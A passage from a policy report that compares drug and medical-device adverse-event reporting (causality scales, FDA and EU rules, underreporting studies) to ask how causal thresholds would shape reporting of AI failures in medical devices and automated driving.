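Questionnaires and flowcharts make the reasoning explicit, but they don't necessarily reach the answer that experts would. Macedo, Marques and colleagues (2005), in *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, ran 200 Portuguese reports through 15 published algorithms and compared the results with the consensus of a five-member panel that used the WHO-UMC categories. On average, the algorithms matched the panel in 47% of cases, with a kappa of 0.26. The Naranjo scale was about average, with 49% agreement and a kappa of 0.23. Mean agreement was 58% for reports without complications such as an underlying disease or a second drug, and 42% for the 120 reports with at least one.

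The panel's ratings show how much the threshold affects the number of cases captured. It rated 106 of the 200 reports as definite or probable and another 59 as possible. If these had been AI incidents, a causal-link rule would have captured roughly the first group, and a suspicion rule would have captured both. A family doctor or pharmacist had already chosen to report all 200 cases, so "possible" cases could well make up a larger share of all harmful events.

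Mouton and colleagues compared WHO-UMC with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart that other researchers had adapted from the Naranjo scale. When the tool's developers had seven people rate 37 published cases, kappa was 0.43, according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*. In Mouton's study, four experienced assessors rated each of 48 cases from South African hospitals, two using each method. Kappa was 0.61 for WHO-UMC and 0.27 for the Liverpool tool.

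Their published ratings can also be used to count how often two assessors would have disagreed about whether to report. This table counts "unassessable" as below the reporting threshold.

| | WHO-UMC | Liverpool tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of "probable" or higher, of 96 | 19 | 32 |
| Ratings of "possible" or higher, of 96 | 49 | 57 |
| Cases that split the two assessors at "probable", of 48 | 5 | 12 |
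| Cases that split the two assessors at "possible", of 48 | 9 | 13 |

Under a "probable" rule, changing the method would have raised the number of reportable ratings from 19 to 32, with the same patients and the same four assessors. Whichever method they used, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely". In a company where one person decides what to report, the number of reports may depend a good deal on who that person is.

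Lowering the threshold did not reduce disagreement. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from the FDA. Three adjudicators rated a set of reports, and the researchers then grouped the ratings into "possible" or higher and everything else. All three agreed on 61% of the reports, compared with the 25% expected if they had tossed coins, but they still disagreed on the rest. A suspicion rule is therefore no easier to apply if someone still has to assess each case. Drug regulators get consistency from spontaneous reports by presuming that the reporter suspects the drug, so nobody has to assess whether the suspicion is justified. An involvement rule has the same advantage.

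Small groups that train together can agree more closely. Ha's three experts failed to reach a modest target, a kappa of 0.50, on their first practice cases. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.641 on a second set and 0.762 on the 337 drug-event pairs in the main study. A regulator could train a panel this way, but it's much harder to see how thousands of companies, each judging its own product, would arrive at a common standard. A group can also agree on the wrong answer. Macedo's team nevertheless used a panel's judgement as the reference standard because no better one exists.

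### Whether AI can do the judging

Early software did not replace experts in judging cause. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, cite a tool whose causality ratings matched those of safety staff at the drug company Roche with an F1 score of 0.71. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant cases a tool finds with the share of its picks that are correct. FDA reviewers accepted software that finds duplicate reports, which they could easily check, but were sceptical of software that judged cause. Ball, Talal and colleagues attribute this scepticism partly to poor explanations and a poor fit with the reviewers' work. A more basic obstacle, they say, is that nobody has fully written down how reviewers decide, so there is little to check an algorithm against.

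Language models have since done fairly well. Ha and colleagues gave four of them 55 cases from the FDA's database, put into a standard format, and asked for a WHO-UMC category for each drug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest kappa against the experts' majority view, at 0.641. In its best overall configuration, it agreed with the experts on 80% of ratings. Agreement was again lower on borderline cases. The model matched 28% of the experts' "possible" ratings, raised 32% to "probable" and lowered 41% to "unlikely". A company that relied on it under a suspicion rule would have failed to report about two in five of the borderline cases.

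Stronger models released since then may well score higher. But this kind of test can measure a model's judgement only up to a point, because the answer key is the opinion of experts who disagree with each other. A model that judged causation better than the experts would lose marks wherever its answers differed from theirs.

*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* breaks the task into the ten Naranjo questions. The best model agreed with human assessors more than 80% of the time on six of them, including rechallenge, placebo and blood levels. Reports rarely contain anything about placebos or blood levels, so the model and the assessors probably both answered "unknown" to those questions most of the time. Agreement was only between 53% and 64% on timing, alternative causes and objective evidence, the questions that decide most cases.

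In *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Ohta and colleagues (2026) report finding no earlier review of the subject and plan to submit their own by the end of December 2026.

### The missed tumour on the Naranjo scale

The Naranjo questions are about drugs, but most have a counterpart for the scan-reading tool that missed a tumour. In this invented set of answers, the integrator investigates promptly and still has the version of the tool the hospital used.

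| Naranjo question (points for yes / no) | Answer for the missed tumour | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports? (+1 / 0) | Yes, of this tool missing small tumours | +1 |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? (+2 / −1) | Yes, the delay followed the all-clear | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the drug stopped? (+1 / 0) | Switching off the tool doesn't undo the delay | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the drug was given again? (+2 / −1) | Yes, a re-run of the same scan gives another all-clear | +2 |
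| 5. Could other causes explain it alone? (−1 / +2) | Yes, the doctor might have missed the tumour unaided | −1 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? (−1 / +1) | Unknown | 0 |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? (+1 / 0) | No, the logs show normal settings and a usable image | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? (+1 / 0) | Yes, the tool finds the tumour at a higher sensitivity setting | +1 |
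| 9. Did the patient react similarly before? (+1 / 0) | No, the tool read the patient's earlier scans correctly | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence? (+1 / 0) | Yes, the saved output and a tumour visible on the scan | +1 |

The total is 6, or "probable". Rechallenge carries over from medicine better than anything else because an engineer, unlike a doctor with a patient, can repeat the test a hundred times without hurting anyone. The engineer can run the scan through the tool again, change one setting at a time, and compare the result with the log from the day of the incident.

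All of this depends on still having the version of the tool that read the scan. If the integrator has replaced the model and kept no copy, questions 4 and 8 become unknown and the score drops to 3, which is only "possible". If someone runs the scan on the new version and it finds the tumour, a careless assessor may answer "no" to question 4 and lower the score to 2, even though the update may have fixed the fault. A routine update can therefore move a case from "probable" to "possible", and so outside a rule that requires a causal link. The AI Act's restriction on altering a system before telling the authorities doesn't help much, because it applies only once there is an incident to report, and the hospital discovered this one a year after the scan. The integrator would have to keep old versions routinely.

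A different problem is that language models can answer the same question differently each time, which Ha's team saw even with the randomness setting at zero. If a tool makes the error in 30% of runs, a single re-run will look normal 70% of the time, which counts against a causal link on the Naranjo scale. With ten re-runs, the error would fail to appear only about 3% of the time. The natural solution is to record how often the error occurs, but the scale allows only yes, no or unknown.

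A high score can also mislead, because most of these points are evidence that the tool made an error. Only question 5 directly addresses whether the error made a difference to the patient. If a second radiologist had independently cleared the scan, the answer to question 5 would still be "yes" and the total would still be 6, although the tool would fail the but-for test. If the doctor would certainly have found the tumour unaided, the total would be 9, or "definite". Better logs alone can't settle whether the error made a difference, because that depends on what a person would have done without the tool. Several radiologists could read the old scan without the tool's result, mixed in with other scans so that they don't know what to look for.

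### Why professionals say they don't report

Everyone in these studies was rating a case that had reached a file. Many never do, and in 1976 the British drug safety specialist William Inman drew up a list of the reasons, which became known as the "seven deadly sins" of doctors who don't report. Later researchers have added to it. Besides lack of time and fear of lawsuits, the list includes:

- **Complacency:** the belief that any drug on the market must be safe.
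- **Ignorance:** not knowing what to report or how, or thinking that only serious reactions count.
- **Indifference:** the belief that one case can't add anything to medical knowledge.
- **Diffidence:** fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion, so that the person reports only when sure that the drug was responsible.
- **Insecurity:** the belief that it is nearly impossible to be sure.

The last two concern the causal threshold. Someone who reports only when certain, and who also thinks certainty is nearly impossible, will almost never report.

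*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries. Diffidence appeared as a reason for underreporting in 29 of the studies (44.6%) and insecurity in 22 (33.8%). In the studies that recorded each reason, an average of about 27% of respondents gave diffidence and 34% gave insecurity. The most common reasons were ignorance, in 86% of the studies, and procrastination or lack of time or interest, in 85%.

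An earlier review by the same team (Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2009) covered 45 studies and found diffidence in 72% of them and insecurity in 67%. The drop since then is weak evidence that attitudes have changed, because the earlier studies came mostly from Europe and the later ones mostly from Asia and Africa, and researchers didn't all ask about the same reasons.

Drug safety schemes ask doctors and pharmacists only for suspicions. If about a quarter of them wait until they are sure, they are applying a much stricter threshold than the scheme does. In the detection model from the previous section, reporters using a 10% threshold recorded 70 of the 200 harms that the system caused. If 27% of reporters privately required 50% instead, the total would fall to about 53. A law that already requires a "reasonable likelihood" could lose even more reports, because a cautious person may read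 "likely" as "proven".

In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, a survey of 210 pharmacists in Ghana, 26% named uncertainty about cause as a reason for underreporting. More named a lack of forms (66%), not knowing the procedure (50%) or lack of time (43%), and a lower causal threshold would not remove those obstacles. The pharmacists were also explaining underreporting in general, which may differ from their own reasons for not reporting.

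Even surveys in which people describe their own behaviour may overstate doubt about cause and understate inertia, because "I wasn't sure it was the drug" sounds more respectable than "I couldn't be bothered". People who ignore surveys may also be the ones who don't report reactions. Response rates in García-Abeijon's review ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the 65 studies properly described those who didn't respond. Few of the surveys used Inman's reasons as answer options, so the reviewers had to sort differently worded replies into his categories. Only three of the studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who hadn't, which is a better way to find out whether an attitude is associated with not reporting.

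Lectures and workshops increase reporting, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect fades. A reporting form can also address the belief that reporters must be sure of the cause, and it can do so every time someone opens it. It could ask a radiologist what the tool showed, what she did next and what happened to the patient, without asking whether the tool was to blame.

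## Underreporting and noise in drug and device reports

Drug safety schemes ask doctors to report suspicions rather than proof, yet most harm from drugs still goes unreported. Regulators also complain that many of the reports they receive are useless. Drug and device schemes have both problems at once, so something besides the causal threshold must contribute, since a low threshold would explain only the useless reports and a high one only the missing reports.

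### What a suspicion rule still misses

The usual estimate that 94% of adverse drug reactions go unreported is the median from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions, for example in a hospital or a general practice, and checked how many had reached the local, regional or national reporting scheme. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so only 2% to 18% were reported. Because of this ninefold spread, a regulator can't multiply its reports by a constant to estimate the true number of harms.

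Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In five studies of general practice, median underreporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

The "true" number of reactions in such studies also depends on causal judgement, because someone had to decide which events the drugs caused. In an invented example, researchers find 100 probable reactions and 60 possible ones, and doctors had reported ten, all of them probable. Underreporting is 90% if the researchers count only probable reactions and 94% if they count both. The choice makes little difference here because doctors reported so few cases.

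In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022), Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who work for a drug company, compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. This accounts for how much people use each drug, but someone in the active study still has to decide what counts as a reaction.

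Many drug reactions go unreported even when there is little doubt about the cause, which suggests that doubt is not the main reason for underreporting. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is usually a reaction to a drug. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, someone had filed a report for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Uncertainty about cause can't explain such a large gap between such similar reactions. Local habits and how easy a hospital makes it to file a report seem likelier explanations.

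### An audit of trial reports

The best evidence on uninformative reports comes from clinical trials. A trial's sponsor has to send urgent reports to FDA and to the doctors running the trial at each site, so one uninformative report can waste dozens of people's time. FDA's office for cancer and blood diseases received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year between 2006 and 2014 (Jarow et al., 2016, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*).

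The researchers, who worked at FDA, randomly sampled 160 urgent reports the office had received in 2015 and judged 22 of them (14%) informative. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 20%.

*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) explains how the other reports failed. An urgent report is due only if an event is serious, unexpected and suspected to be a reaction to the drug, and 38 of the 160 reports (about 24%) met all three criteria. The auditors then set aside 16 of those because the events were "anticipated", which in FDA's usage means that they often happen to such patients anyway. That left 22 reports, or about 14% of the total.

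| Result of the audit | Reports, of 160 |
|---|---|
| The event was already listed as a known effect of the drug | about 86 |
| The event was not listed, but the report failed another criterion | about 36 |
| The report met all three criteria, but the event was anticipated | 16 |
| Informative | 22 |

In the largest group, 86 reports, FDA already knew about the effect, so sponsors should not have sent the reports urgently even if they were certain that the drug was responsible. A low causal threshold therefore does not explain these reports. Weak evidence of causation could have been the only fault in at most 52 reports, about a third of the sample.

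"Informative" here means that a report met the rule and wasn't about an anticipated event, not that the drug turned out to be responsible. The audit also doesn't show whether any of the other 138 reports was an early sign of real harm. FDA has an interest in the result, since its staff have to read the reports. But the finding that more than half of the reports plainly broke a simple rule is hard to dispute.

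### Tightening the US trial rule

The audit followed a natural experiment created by FDA's stricter trial rule of 2010, which was adopted for other reasons but allowed a comparison of before and after. The rule requires evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event. Under the earlier, vaguer rule, sponsors often reported large numbers of serious events without enough context to interpret them, according to *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

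The new rule took effect on 28 March 2011, and FDA gave sponsors until 28 September to comply fully, according to CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Presentation Slides* (2021). CTTI is a partnership between FDA and Duke University that works to improve trials. The final guidance on applying the rule came only in December 2012.

Jarow and colleagues found a slight increase in the number of urgent reports that commercial sponsors submitted per drug application per year. That number should have fallen if sponsors had followed the rule.

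That result doesn't prove that the threshold had no effect, because FDA also changed who judges whether an event was related to the drug. Doctors running trials used to make that judgement. Health Imaging's *NEJM* describes how the new rule gave it to the sponsor, which now receives reports of every serious event. Sponsors therefore applied a stricter test, but probably to more events, so the two changes may have partly cancelled out.

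The evidence is also limited to a single office, and cancer patients suffer many serious events whatever drug they take. The figures end in 2014, two years after the final guidance. Jarow and colleagues had no audit from before 2010 for comparison, so the share of informative reports could have risen from even less than 14%. Still, the figures do rule out the large drop that FDA was hoping for.

Part of the explanation is that sponsors lack the skills to apply a stricter test. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022), FDA's Robert Temple says that some sponsors are anxious about leaving something out, but that the main reason is that the judgement is "not so simple to do", especially for a small company without safety experts. Jarow and colleagues blame reporting rules that differ between countries, liability risks and unclear thresholds for analysing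 events in groups. A company that runs one trial in several countries has a reason to follow the broadest rule everywhere. The international guideline E2A uses the phrase "cannot be ruled out", which could be read more broadly than the new US test.

Fear of blame recurs in later research. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites a US study by Perez and colleagues, based on two surveys and 20 interviews with trial staff. That study found little or no reduction in workload after the rule changed, mainly because sponsors worried about what would happen if they misjudged the cause. In focus groups held by Thompson's team, 23 staff at British academic trials units described a similar need to balance proportionate reporting against playing safe. These staff were volunteers, and too few to show how common the attitude is.

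Sponsors tend to apply a lower reporting threshold than the law requires, because failing to report an important event may lead to a lawsuit or regulatory action, while a needless report mostly wastes other people's time. Once a product is on sale, companies can instead have an incentive to underreport, particularly where reports become public.

FDA has kept the stricter test and tried to explain it better. Its final guidance of December 2025 includes recommendations on the two parts of the rule that require sponsors to assess events in groups. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, FDA revised its advice on those analyses after the 2021 draft. It is too early to know whether the guidance has reduced the number of reports. Britain left its causal threshold unchanged but reduced the number of bodies that receive each report. Since April 2026, sponsors there have sent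 reports of unexpected suspected reactions only to the regulator and no longer to an ethics committee as well.

### Europe's reform of 2010

The EU expanded reporting for marketed drugs in the same year. EU law had defined an adverse reaction as a harmful and unintended response at normal doses. Directive 2010/84/EU dropped the dose condition, so the definition also covers harm from overdoses, misuse and medication errors. It also required every member state to accept reports directly from patients, which some countries already did.

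Neither change lowered the causal threshold. A reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm was still enough for a report. The wider definition covered more circumstances of use, and direct reporting let patients tell the authorities themselves. A patient who took a double dose by mistake and fainted could now report it herself, but she still needed as much reason to suspect the drug as before.

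The reform also brought in milder reactions. Bernaus and Bournissen (2026), in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, compare five regulators and find that only the EU requires companies to report non-serious reactions individually, within 90 days. In the United States, companies include them in periodic reports. The EU also requires companies to report serious reactions individually within 15 days even when the reaction is already on the label, whereas US companies can include those in periodic reports too. Comparing European and American totals would therefore reveal very little about causal thresholds.

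Any rise in European reports after the reform has the same problem, but the timing helps separate some of the causes. Patients gained the right to report in 2012, while the 90-day duty took full effect only in November 2017. Countries that had already accepted patients' reports for years can also serve as a comparison group for those that hadn't. If reports rose after 2012 mainly in countries where patients were newly allowed to report, patients' reports would be the most likely reason.

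### Late reports about devices

Most of the evidence on medical devices comes from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. Manufacturers file the vast majority of these reports and have 30 days to submit each one.

A 2025 study in *The BMJ* covered 4,432,548 manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% took longer. BMJ Group's count of over 1.2 million late reports includes 685,094 with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

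The causal threshold was the same for all 3,028 manufacturers in the study, yet three of them and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This suggests that the practices of particular companies caused many of the delays. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in 2020, and that it had not held back customers' complaints. If so, the reports were late because nobody had checked the service records for possible harm, and a lower threshold wouldn't have helped.

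Causal judgement may still play some part in late reporting. Madris Kinard, a former FDA official who now runs a company that analyses device reports, says in KFF Health News' *Patients Facing Death Are Opting for a Lifesaving Heart Device* that manufacturers often take more than 30 days to investigate the root cause. The law doesn't require a company to know the cause before it reports, but a company can still choose to wait until it does. The *BMJ* researchers couldn't determine why reports were late, and relied on dates the manufacturers supplied.

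Late reports were more common for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%), excluding reports without valid dates. About 7% of death reports were late. *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database*, which covers 1991 to 2022, found that manufacturers took an average of 80 days to report a death. The 7% figure and the 80-day average are compatible because a few reports that arrive years late can greatly raise an average, and the second study also includes much older reports.

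### Deaths filed under other headings

Even a device report that arrives on time can be misclassified. Whoever files the report labels it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) used software to search the written descriptions for phrases such as "patient expired", then read a random sample of 1,000 reports that were not classified as deaths. The patient had died in 23% of the reports that the software flagged outside the death category. They estimate that there were about 31,500 such deaths, or 17% of all the deaths they identified.

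Some of these may not be errors, because the category depends on a causal judgement as well as on what happened to the patient. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says that reporters should choose the death category only if they believe the device was, or may have been, a factor in the death. Suppose an infusion pump stops and the patient dies the next day. The manufacturer should file a death report if it thinks the pump may have contributed, but it can properly file a malfunction report if it concludes that the patient died of cancer. Lalani and colleagues add that a death of unknown cause belongs in the death category. Their figures don't separate the reports that followed these rules from the ones that broke them.

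The choice of category affects who reads the report. Lalani and colleagues say that deaths are the only category in which FDA routinely reviews every report, while FDA says it reviews all the device reports it receives. Even if FDA is right, anyone who searches the public database for deaths will miss the report about the patient with the infusion pump.

The form in effect combines two questions: whether the patient died and whether the device may have contributed. The database has a separate field for the patient's outcome, but FDA describes it as the outcome "attributed to" the event, so it also involves causation. Asking only whether the patient was alive would require no causal judgement and would let researchers count deaths without relying on the manufacturer's opinion of its own product.

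### A recall and a disputed alarm

Reports that prove little by themselves can point to a real defect. In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, an investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. If one user complains of a cough, nobody can say whether the machine caused it. But an engineer can open the machine and see the crumbling foam, which established that there was a defect, though not which patients it had made ill.

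The US device rule already has a low causal threshold for reporting, but the threshold couldn't help FDA while the reports containing the warning stayed with the manufacturer.

Many reports can also cause alarm about a product that may be working well. The HeartMate 3 is a pump that surgeons implant in people with severe heart failure. KFF Health News found more than 4,500 reports since August 2017 in which the pump may have caused or contributed to a death. Kinard regards the number as a warning sign. In nearly 90% of those reports, the manufacturer, Thoratec, said it had found no problem with the device or how it was used.

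The number means little unless we know how many people have the pump and how ill they were. Intermacs, a registry of heart pump patients, had recorded 12,000 to 14,000 HeartMate 3 implants since 2017, and in published research patients have a better than even chance of living at least five years. If somewhat fewer than half die within that time, there would be thousands of deaths even if the pump had no faults. Francis Pagani, a surgeon who leads the group overseeing the registry, says the HeartMate 3 has the best outcomes of any pump of its kind. The FDA also considers its benefits to outweigh its risks.

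The total therefore probably doesn't show that the pump kills more people than it saves. But the matter isn't fully settled, because outsiders can't freely check the registry, and a former director in FDA's device office told KFF Health News that the deaths need more study. Even a pump with the best average results can also have a part that sometimes fails.

Two of the deaths involved that possibility. In both cases, Thoratec examined the pump and confirmed that a locking arm was bent, but reported to the FDA that a direct link with the death "could not conclusively be established". However, surgeons who treated one of the patients wrote in a medical journal that the defect had let air into the bloodstream and caused irreversible brain damage. The company denied liability in both cases. It settled one lawsuit, and the other was still under way when KFF Health News published its account.

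Under a rule that required an established cause, Thoratec would have had no duty to report either death. Under a "more likely than not" rule, its duty would have depended on whether its own engineers agreed with the surgeons. The US rule requires a report if the device may have contributed, so FDA received both reports, along with thousands of others about events that may have had nothing to do with the pump.

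### How much depends on the threshold

The bent locking arms are the clearest case here of a record that exists because the threshold was low. The evidence that thresholds affect the total number of reports is much weaker. A stricter US trial rule did not visibly reduce reports, and the European reform did not change the threshold. Late reporting varies enormously between companies that follow the same rule.

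The detection example, in which an AI system caused 200 of 10,000 serious events, roughly shows how the threshold and people's willingness to report combine. With full compliance, a 10% threshold records 70 of the 200 harms. If people report only 6% of the events that meet the trigger, a share borrowed from the median in Hazell and Shakir's review, the same threshold records about four. Dropping the causal test raises that to 12, along with 588 unrelated events. Lawmakers could get far more harms recorded by getting people to report what the rule already covers, although that is harder than changing a phrase in a law.

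The example assumes that the threshold doesn't affect willingness to report, but it probably does, because a doctor who doesn't have to judge the cause has one less reason to put off the form. Nobody can isolate that effect from reforms that change several things at once. A regulator could measure it by giving half of its hospitals a form that asks for every serious event during a product's use and the other half a form that asks only for suspected harm, with the same deadline and the same people reporting. If researchers also searched the patient files in both groups, they could see how many harms each form missed and how much extra reading each one created.

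## What AI failure records contain under different triggers

Nobody has tested experimentally how the reporting trigger changes what AI failure records contain, but existing public records can be compared because they use different triggers. Makers of medical devices report to the FDA when they suspect a device contributed to harm, while carmakers report crashes in which an automated driving system was involved, whether or not they suspect it contributed. Public databases of AI incidents mostly record events that journalists have already covered. The comparison is rough because the records also differ in who reports, what the form contains and how anyone learns of a failure. These differences seem to explain more of what is missing from the records than the causal threshold does.

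### AI-enabled medical devices

Many of the reports that the FDA receives about AI-enabled devices contain too little information to tell whether the problem was related to AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 such reports. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to AI, and they could not tell for another 148 (34.5%). The share in which AI may have played a part is therefore between 25% and 60%.

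Even the number of reports about AI devices is uncertain. Published counts include 266, in an analysis that *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites; 489, in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025); 943, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025); and at least 1,401, in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). These counts cover different years, and the researchers also disagree about what an AI device is. The analysis of 266 reports left out blood glucose meters because their approval documents gave no sign that the meters themselves used machine learning. Babic and colleagues include one such product, made by DarioHealth, which accounts for 275 of their 943 reports.

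Two products, DarioHealth's meter and a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes, account for 63% of the reports in Babic's data. The paper reports that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its own table doesn't support the 98% figure, since the four largest product codes add up to only 82%. A large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a product is dangerous, because, as Babic and colleagues point out, these manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting.

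In the analysis of 266 reports on AI devices, one mammography model accounted for 184. Most of the problems were mechanical, such as scanner arms that moved on their own. Algorithm processing errors were the main problem in only 25 reports, about 9%.

User errors made up 7% of those events but were about four times as likely to involve harm as device faults. Five reports concerned people whose home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm during a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but can't detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. US device law counts user error as a possible contribution to harm, which helps explain why these reports exist. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act, a provider could try to argue that such errors were unexpected, but that would be hard to believe after the first few cases.

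### A form with no field for the algorithm

Suppose the hospital's scan reader misses a tumour and the integrator files a US device report. The product code identifies the type of device, and the event type is death, injury or malfunction. The database has no categories suited to AI problems, as Babic and colleagues note, so these fields don't show whether the model misread the image or the program failed to load it. The written description could show which happened, but only if its author knew that the product contained AI and thought this worth mentioning.

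Other countries have the same problem. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed databases from 20 regulators and found that most don't mark devices as AI-enabled, mainly because the standard naming systems for devices have no terms for AI. The team had to screen reports by hand to find harmful events involving AI devices, and text-processing software was not accurate enough to help. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues doubt that every product on it belongs there.

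Reuters matched device reports to that list and found 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The 1,401 reports cover any fault in a product that contains AI, including a broken part. The 115 can include ordinary software bugs and leave out AI errors that the person reporting described only by their effects, so neither figure is a count of AI failures.

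Many reports also have blank fields. In Babic's data, every report lacks the location of the event, 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for devices in general), and 32% omit the date of the event (compared with 22%). Location matters for AI because a model can perform worse on patients who differ from those in its training data. A better form would only partly solve the problem, since DarioHealth noted in some reports that the user had refused to help or never replied.

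Babic and colleagues also criticise how companies classify events. Both deaths in their data involved users of DarioHealth's meter, and the reports either give no sign that the device was involved or describe the death as unrelated to it. Classifying these events as deaths does look like an error, because that category requires a belief that the device may have contributed. Their objection to an "injury" report from HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, is less convincing. A patient received a false negative result and later needed urgent treatment. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category because the company traced the mistake to a human analyst and not the software. But the US rule counts user error as a contribution, and a wrong result from the product's own analysis could well have delayed the patient's care.

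Forms designed for AI ask about cause more directly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD's framework records whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories for overreliance, misuse and human error. The European Commission's draft templates ask for the likely cause and leave the definitive root cause to the final report. They also ask for the software version, which engineers would need to reproduce the error on the right model. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions without enough guidance may still produce uninformative reports.

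Some AI failures can't be seen in a report about a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that assigns an 80% chance of disease to a patient who turns out not to have it. This isn't evidence of a fault, because the tool also gave the patient a 20% chance of not having the disease. But if the tool gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. Lowering the causal threshold for reporting wouldn't reveal this unless someone also pooled the cases.

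### Surgical navigation and the makers' replies

Reuters' main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports.

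That is roughly nine times as many reports a year. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence enough that the AI was the cause. Surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, and reporting may have changed too. Nobody can calculate the rate of reports per operation without knowing the number of operations in each period. The form also has no way to record whether a problem came from the machine-learning features or the rest of the system.

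Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

Integra's description would fit an involvement rule. Under the US device rule, use alone doesn't require a report, so a manufacturer that filed only required reports would have had some reason to suspect the device. But companies often report more than the law requires, and doctors and patients can also report, so a single report may mean no more than Integra says.

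Medtronic also disputed reports about its heart monitors. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It told Reuters that some of the incidents came from problems with displaying data, not from the AI, but declined to explain each one fully. Under a causal-link rule that relied on the company's own judgement, there might have been one report instead of at least 16.

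The report with the plainest statement about AI described no harm. It concerned Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, and called the algorithm "faulty" because the software labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate any safety issue.

### Car crashes and the 30-second window

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), avoids most of these arguments by not asking whether automation caused a crash. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. Automated driving systems do all the driving in at least some conditions, while Level 2 systems steer and control speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout.

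Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a sufficiently serious crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This window includes crashes in which the driver took over, or the system switched itself off, shortly before impact. A rule that covered only systems active at the moment of impact would miss them. The window also includes failed attempts to turn the system on.

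The carmaker has to establish whether the system was engaged, but not whether it made a mistake. The deadline starts when the carmaker receives information about the crash from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. It can't delay the deadline by continuing to investigate, though a provider might be able to under the narrow reading of the AI Act.

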